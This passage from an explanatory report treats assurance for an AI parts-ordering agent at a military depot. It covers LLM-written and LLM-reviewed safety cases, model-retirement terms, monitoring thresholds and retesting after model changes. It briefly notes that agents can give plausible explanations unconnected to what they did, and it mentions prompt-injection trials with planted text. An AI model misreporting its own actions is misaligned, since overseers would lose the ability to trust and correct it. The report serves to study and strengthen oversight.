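Most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Money spent on safety cases usually comes out of other safety work. If the depot could afford only one of a more elaborate case and a barcode check at the loading bay, it should probably buy the barcode check.

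Habli and colleagues want research into whether safety cases help and how they might do so. For example, the slow manual work of building a case may make engineers understand their system better. If so, a tool that did the work for them could remove that benefit.

### Cases that language models write or review

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) also considers whether people produce good cases because of the struggle or despite it. If the struggle is necessary, automation would produce the document without the understanding that comes from working on it; otherwise, automation would save effort and lose nothing.

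There is already pressure to automate the writing of assurance arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap, which suggests that software could generate certification documents.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that drafts security cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The agent searched the manufacturer's documents and wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) referred to a document. The other 49 may point to gaps in the manufacturer's records.

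This measures whether an engineer can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct or supports the claim. An agent that cited the depot's report of 3,000 clean runs would get full marks for that item, although the report doesn't support Claim 1. Ikhwantri and colleagues also built a program to check whether each piece of text supports the next. It was right 88% of the time, but it was tested on at most 30 pairs of statements. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that a generated case can have a valid structure and still lack coherent reasoning or links to evidence.

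Models have also reviewed cases that people wrote. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected 960 reviews of four such cases from four models. The models gave similar average ratings, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance. This result is uncertain because the study used only four cases and most ratings fell within a narrow range.

Some of the models' reviews were useful. One pointed out that a safety case for Baidu's self-driving software used the same test logs to support two claims, and raised the question of whether the logs covered both. The models gave better reviews when they had step-by-step instructions and, in most cases, an example.

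Other reviews contained errors. The safety case for a medical infusion pump used the label "G3" for two claims, one with evidence and one without, and one model's review described both as lacking evidence. The models also sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist and missed claims marked as unfinished. At the depot, a reviewer with that weakness could overlook the missing evidence under Claim 5. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

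An integrator can reasonably use a model to suggest defeaters, because a reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes. Letting a model write the answers is riskier. A fluent reply to the doubt about the 2% could persuade a busy risk owner that somebody had measured it. Also, if the same model drafted and reviewed the case, one flaw in the model could cause errors in both steps. People should therefore write the reasons for accepting each residual risk themselves.

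### Checking that the decision-maker understands

Writing a good safety case used to be fair evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this no longer holds when organisations are in a hurry and AI can write the documents. They propose that the decision-maker also write a personal understanding statement, a small assurance case that their own understanding is sufficient for the decision. Their trial with the fictional robot maker mainly tested this idea.

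The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and how people have framed that decision. The decision-maker should be able to explain each one, reason about it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand, say whether it matters, and note anything that makes them uneasy, because unease may point to a defeater that nobody has written down.

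The depot's risk owner might face questions like these:

| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why does no confidence level apply to the 0.69? | Nobody measured the share of errors with a common cause |
| Predict | What happens if that share doubles to 4%? | The result rises to 0.88, not to 1.38 |
| Challenge | Which claim has the weakest support? | Claim 5, because it has no evidence |
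| Revise | What if the provider changes the model tonight? | The main claim lapses and the clerks take over |

A risk owner doesn't need to be able to derive every figure. Barrett and colleagues accept that decision-makers must sometimes defer to others, provided they have good grounds. The depot's risk owner could rely on a statistician for the correlation formula but should know that repeated scenarios provide less evidence than distinct ones.

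The statement refers to a longer document, the "understanding basis", which covers the quality of the argument and its links to evidence. It also covers simplifications that aren't strictly true, and whether they are accurate enough for the decision. One such simplification is treating tests as independent, which may be accurate enough for 3,688 different live requests. But for 300 scenarios run ten times each, the same simplification changes the result from 0.69 to 3.8.

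Barrett and colleagues showed that they could write such tests for all four subjects and all five abilities. They didn't give them to any decision-maker, so nobody knows whether the tests are practical or whether they distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer. A risk owner could memorise the four answers above in a minute. An assessor who tried the method at the depot should therefore hold back some questions and change the figures in the others.

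## Keeping the argument true after deployment

Suppose the depot repairs its draft case and finishes the tests, and the risk owner approves Configuration 1 for all 200 daily requests. Kapusta and colleagues argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. The approval should therefore lapse if the depot stops that work, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Why the case expires

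The provider may update or retire the model, and other parts of the agent can change too. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent whose built-in tools had different names and parameters, and gave users of the old version 18 days to switch. Anthropic's October 2026 interface no longer accepts the "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary. An integrator who had fixed the temperature to make tests more repeatable would have to test again without it.

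The mission can change even when the software doesn't, for example when the unit receives a new type of truck. Attackers also learn, so a trial with planted text shows only how well the agent resists the tricks testers knew at the time, and somebody may publish a more effective one the following week.

The long life of military equipment makes the problem worse, since the depot's trucks could outlast dozens of AI models. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox", in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but need to update its software and AI within days or hours.

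### What providers promise about versions

An integrator can "pin" a model by requesting an exact version instead of an alias such as "latest". A provider can change the model behind an alias without warning to the software that uses it. Google, for example, changed the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May.

Pinning doesn't always work either. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 56 days after releasing the older model for general use. Gemini 4 Argon will be replaced about as quickly. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on 1 December that requests for Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. It told customers their software would keep working because the two models share an interface. The depot's orders would therefore still go through, but the evidence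 about brake parts would describe a model that no longer handled those orders.

The table compares these terms with those of Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS, in *Model lifecycle*, as of early December 2026.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens at retirement | Other terms that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Each active model has an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release |
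| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice |
| Microsoft, commercial cloud | At least 60 days, with the date normally set at launch for 18 months later | Standard deployments move to a new model, or stop if the customer has chosen that | No extensions; security problems can bring retirement forward |
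| Microsoft, US government cloud | At least 60 days | Standard deployments move to a new model where one is available | Customers may get only about 30 days to test the replacement there |
| AWS, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | During the notice period, customers may lose access after 15 days without use |
| Google, Gemini interface | 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Requests for Argon go to another model | The old name keeps working |

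A claim can rest on published terms until the model's earliest retirement date or the end of the notice period if notice came today, whichever is later. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as active. Opus 5.5 would stay available until at least 22 September 2027, long enough for the depot's six-month claim. Haiku 4.5's earliest retirement date had already passed, so the published terms supported a claim about it for only the 60-day notice period.

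OpenAI's six months' notice would just cover the depot's claim, but the company has sometimes given less. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Anthropic made an exception in customers' favour by keeping Claude Opus 3 available on request after retiring it in January 2026, but an integrator can't plan on that.

The terms for retiring a model depend on both who made it and where the customer gets it. When one version of GPT-4o was retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved commercial customers to GPT-5.1 and government customers to GPT-4.1. A government team that had prepared by testing GPT-5.1 would have tested the wrong model.

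Microsoft's commercial customers can set a deployment to upgrade as soon as a new default model appears, to upgrade when its current model is retired, or to never upgrade and stop working at retirement. The depot should choose to stop, because its clerks can take over. A service with no fallback might reasonably prefer an untested model to none.

### An indicator for each assumption

The dependency register already records how a broken assumption would show. To act on it, the depot also needs a threshold for each sign, a named owner and an agreed response. These entries show the idea, though the thresholds are judgements:

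| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the one tested | Version name in each reply; answers to 100 old requests | A new name, or more changed answers than repeat runs usually give | Integrator | Hold consignments and return to the clerks |
| The agent makes at most 1 error per 1,000 requests | Wrong orders that the guard or a clerk catches | 4 in a block of 1,000 requests | Integrator | Limit the agent to ordinary parts and trace each error |
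| The tests resemble the work | Share of requests for vehicles missing from the tests | 1% | Workshop supervisor | Send those requests to clerks |
| Known attacks fail | Time since the last attack trial | 3 months, or a newly published method | Security officer | Repeat the trial; stop the agent if an attack works |
| Clerks can take over | Time they need to clear 100 requests in a drill | Half a day | Depot commander | Train or add clerks |

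Counting caught errors gives a much earlier warning than counting wrong dispatches. At the permitted rates, the agent averages one error every five days but only one wrong dispatch every 50. An agent exactly at its limit would reach the threshold of four errors by chance in about 2% of blocks, or once or twice a year. If its error rate rose tenfold, it would reach the threshold in any given block about 99% of the time. If the rate only doubled, the chance would be about 14%, so the decline could go unnoticed for weeks.

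The depot also has to know which system produced each count. Every run's log should therefore record the settings and the versions of the connecting software, tools and guard rules, as well as the model version, instructions and catalogue. For files the depot controls, the log can store a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anybody edits the file. The depot can't calculate a digest for the hosted model, so it has to rely on the provider's version name and the repeated requests.

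### Sorting changes by the claims they touch

If any item in Configuration 1 changes, the main claim no longer applies, but much of the evidence, such as the evidence on permissions, may still hold. The integrator can work out what to repeat by asking which of the case's six supporting claims the change could make false.

| Change | Claims it touches | What the depot does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | The agent's error rate, the guard's miss rate, the share of errors with a common cause, and the version in use | Falls back to the clerks and retests |
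| A tool returns its results in a new format | The agent's error rate and the version in use | Retests, because the model reads those results |
| The guard gets a new rule | The guard's miss rate, and whether every order passes through it | Repeats the planted errors and checks what the agent does after a block |
| The unit receives a new type of truck | The agent's and guard's error rates for that truck | Restricts the agent to the old types until tests cover the new one |
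| The provider stops identifying versions | The version in use | Withdraws the agent, unless it can identify the version another way |

A new model affects the guard's figure because the 72 planted errors imitated the old model's errors. Even if the guard caught all 72, it might miss many of the new model's errors.

The list of configuration items can have gaps. The depot's catalogue isn't part of Configuration 1, so a new edition wouldn't end the claim, even though a misleading entry in it could raise the error rate. The integrator should add the catalogue to the configuration at the next renewal.

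### Dynamic safety cases and continuous assurance

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Later that year, researchers proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which developers would link claims to measurements, a practice borrowed from self-driving cars. When a measurement or the system changed, software would flag the affected part of the argument for people to revise. The researchers illustrated this with a template about cyberattacks, not a safety case in use.

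*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents. It recommends tracking assumptions so that a change invalidates whatever relied on them, and proposes "invalidation latency" as a measure of how well this works. At the depot, that could be the time between a silent model change and the moment orders stop. If the integrator repeated the old requests only once each morning, up to 200 orders could pass through a changed model. Repeating them before each of the two daily batches would halve that number, and the consignments would still be at the gate. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the delay in a working organisation.

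Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, goes further towards a working system, for agents that write software or design electronics. Each piece of evidence names the exact version it concerns and lists the changes that would invalidate it. Four of the rules would suit the depot:

- A failed test counts against a claim even if other tests passed.
- Nobody may weaken the pass mark while a check is under way.
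- If nobody knows everything that a result depends on, the team repeats more tests, not fewer.
- The system checks its authorisation again immediately before an action takes effect.

The last rule matters because the stock record might change an hour after a clerk approves a brake order. Koch has published code for the scheme, but its tests show only that the code follows its own rules in prepared scenarios. Koch does not claim that it improves safety in production.

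Koch also reviewed coding agents, monitoring products and research available by September 2026, and found no public system that combined all the elements of the scheme. Among related projects that have run tests, Proof-or-Stop reports results from attempts to tamper with its records, and DEMM-Bench shows that a system can claim too much if it checks only that a log exists. An integrator cannot tell from either result whether continuous assurance would reduce wrong dispatches.

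Defence versions are also still only planned. Sofia and colleagues recommend developing ways to certify systems incrementally between 2027 and 2029, then testing the whole approach under realistic conditions by 2030.

### Testing a replacement model

Suppose the provider replaces the depot's model, which voids the 2,995 clean tests. The integrator could rerun the stored requests in a simulated depot within hours. Several errors would be enough to reject the new model. But a clean result would be weaker evidence than before, because the requests may be months old and engineers may have adjusted the agent's instructions until it handled those particular requests well.

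OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before switching. If the two chose different parts for 40 of 3,000 requests, storeroom workers could concentrate on checking those 40. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both models make, such as ordering the standard brake kit for the truck with the winch.

Collecting as many new live requests would take 15 days, and the depot could use those days in several ways. In shadow running, as in the earlier trial with copied requests, clerks still place the real orders. In a staged release, the new model handles a small share of real orders, here a random 20 a day, and clerks handle the rest. The table gives the expected number of wrong dispatches over 15 days:

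| Option | If the new agent meets its threshold | If it is ten times worse than the clerks | What the depot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0.6 | 0.6 | How the agent handles 3,000 requests, but not how its orders affect later ones |
| Staged release | 0.57 | 1.14 | How it handles 300 requests, including the effects of its orders |
| Human desk alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | Nothing about the new agent |
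| Immediate switch | 0.3 | 6 | How it handles 3,000 requests, at the unit's risk |

Shadow running is the best start because it gathers ten times as much evidence as the staged release and adds no risk beyond the clerks' own errors. It requires enough clerks for the full workload. A staged release should follow to reveal problems that appear only when the agent's orders change the stock. Starting that stage with ordinary parts would be safer, but would provide little evidence about brakes.

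Whether there is time for this depends on how much notice the provider gives. The full case requires 3,688 clean requests, which would take 19 days to collect. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would leave 41 days for repairs, a second attempt and a staged release. Only 2,800 live requests would arrive during Google's two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, so the clerks would have to take over before the shadow trial was complete.

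### One wrong dispatch in the first week

Suppose the new agent passes, enters full service and makes one wrong dispatch in its first week, out of 1,400 requests. That is about seven times the permitted rate, but an agent exactly at the threshold would make at least one wrong dispatch in its first week about 13% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be roughly 0.2 to 40 per 10,000 requests, which includes the threshold of 1, the clerks' rate of 2 and rates far worse than either.

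The event should still change the risk owner's opinion. Suppose they had thought there was a 5% chance that the agent's true rate was 10 per 10,000 and a 95% chance that it was at the threshold. A week with exactly one wrong dispatch is 2.8 times as likely under the worse rate, so the 5% should rise to about 13%. A second wrong dispatch in the same week would be much stronger evidence, since an agent at the threshold would make two or more in fewer than 1% of weeks.

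The cause of a wrong dispatch may matter more than the number of wrong dispatches. The target allows some, but the case also includes the claim that every order passes through the guard. If the investigation finds that even one order bypassed the guard, that claim is false. If a storeroom worker picked up the wrong box, the event counts against the allowance for other causes. If the agent misunderstood a modified truck, the integrator has to check whether the tests included such trucks.

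The depot should therefore hold similar orders, inspect recent consignments of the same part and send safety-critical requests to clerks until somebody finds the cause. The risk owner should decide in advance how to respond to a second event, because a commander waiting for parts will find it easy to explain each mistake away.

Live service probably can't settle the matter before the six-month claim expires. Even without a second wrong dispatch, the roughly 47,400 requests needed after one failure would take 237 days.

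### How upkeep can fail

Automatic updates may keep a case current without anybody rethinking it. Suppose a better model cuts the agent's own errors from 9.8 to 4.9 per 10,000 requests, while the stock feed still causes 0.2. The share of errors with a common cause rises from 2% to nearly 4%, so the software marks the claim about that share as false. Yet wrong dispatches from both kinds of error fall from 0.69 to about 0.45 per 10,000. A person who understood the argument would see that the claim should limit the number of common-cause errors rather than their share.

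Software could also keep every claim marked as true when the argument no longer makes sense, for example because clerks have started approving orders without reading them. Dykstra warns that agents can produce plausible explanations with little connection to what happened, and that they may help analyse the system they belong to. The depot's agent should therefore not write the reasons for renewing its own case. At each six-month renewal, somebody outside the project could build a new counter-case without starting from the existing diagram.

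Monitoring also detects only the failures people designed it to detect. The guard can't count an unsuitable brake kit if the order breaks no rule. Random audits can find unexpected problems, but only common ones. If staff opened ten crates a day, they would find a wrong dispatch about once every 1,000 days at the permitted rate, whereas they would find a new fault affecting one crate in 100 in about ten days. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that monitoring offers little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. A storeroom worker who notices a strange pattern should be able to hold a crate without waiting for an indicator to reach its threshold.

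Fallbacks weaken when nobody uses them. Clerks who stop handling orders forget the catalogue, and new staff may never learn it. The depot could give clerks a random 20 requests a day, including difficult ones. The clerks' error rate is twice the agent's threshold, so this would cause about one extra wrong dispatch every 500 days if the agent's error rate were exactly at the threshold. That small increase is worth accepting to keep clerks able to take over, and the practice would also keep the figures for the human desk up to date.

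The integrator should also run the 100 old requests every week through the backup model from a second provider. Under AWS's terms, a depot that doesn't use its backup for 15 days during the notice period could lose access to it, and might not find out until its main model fails.
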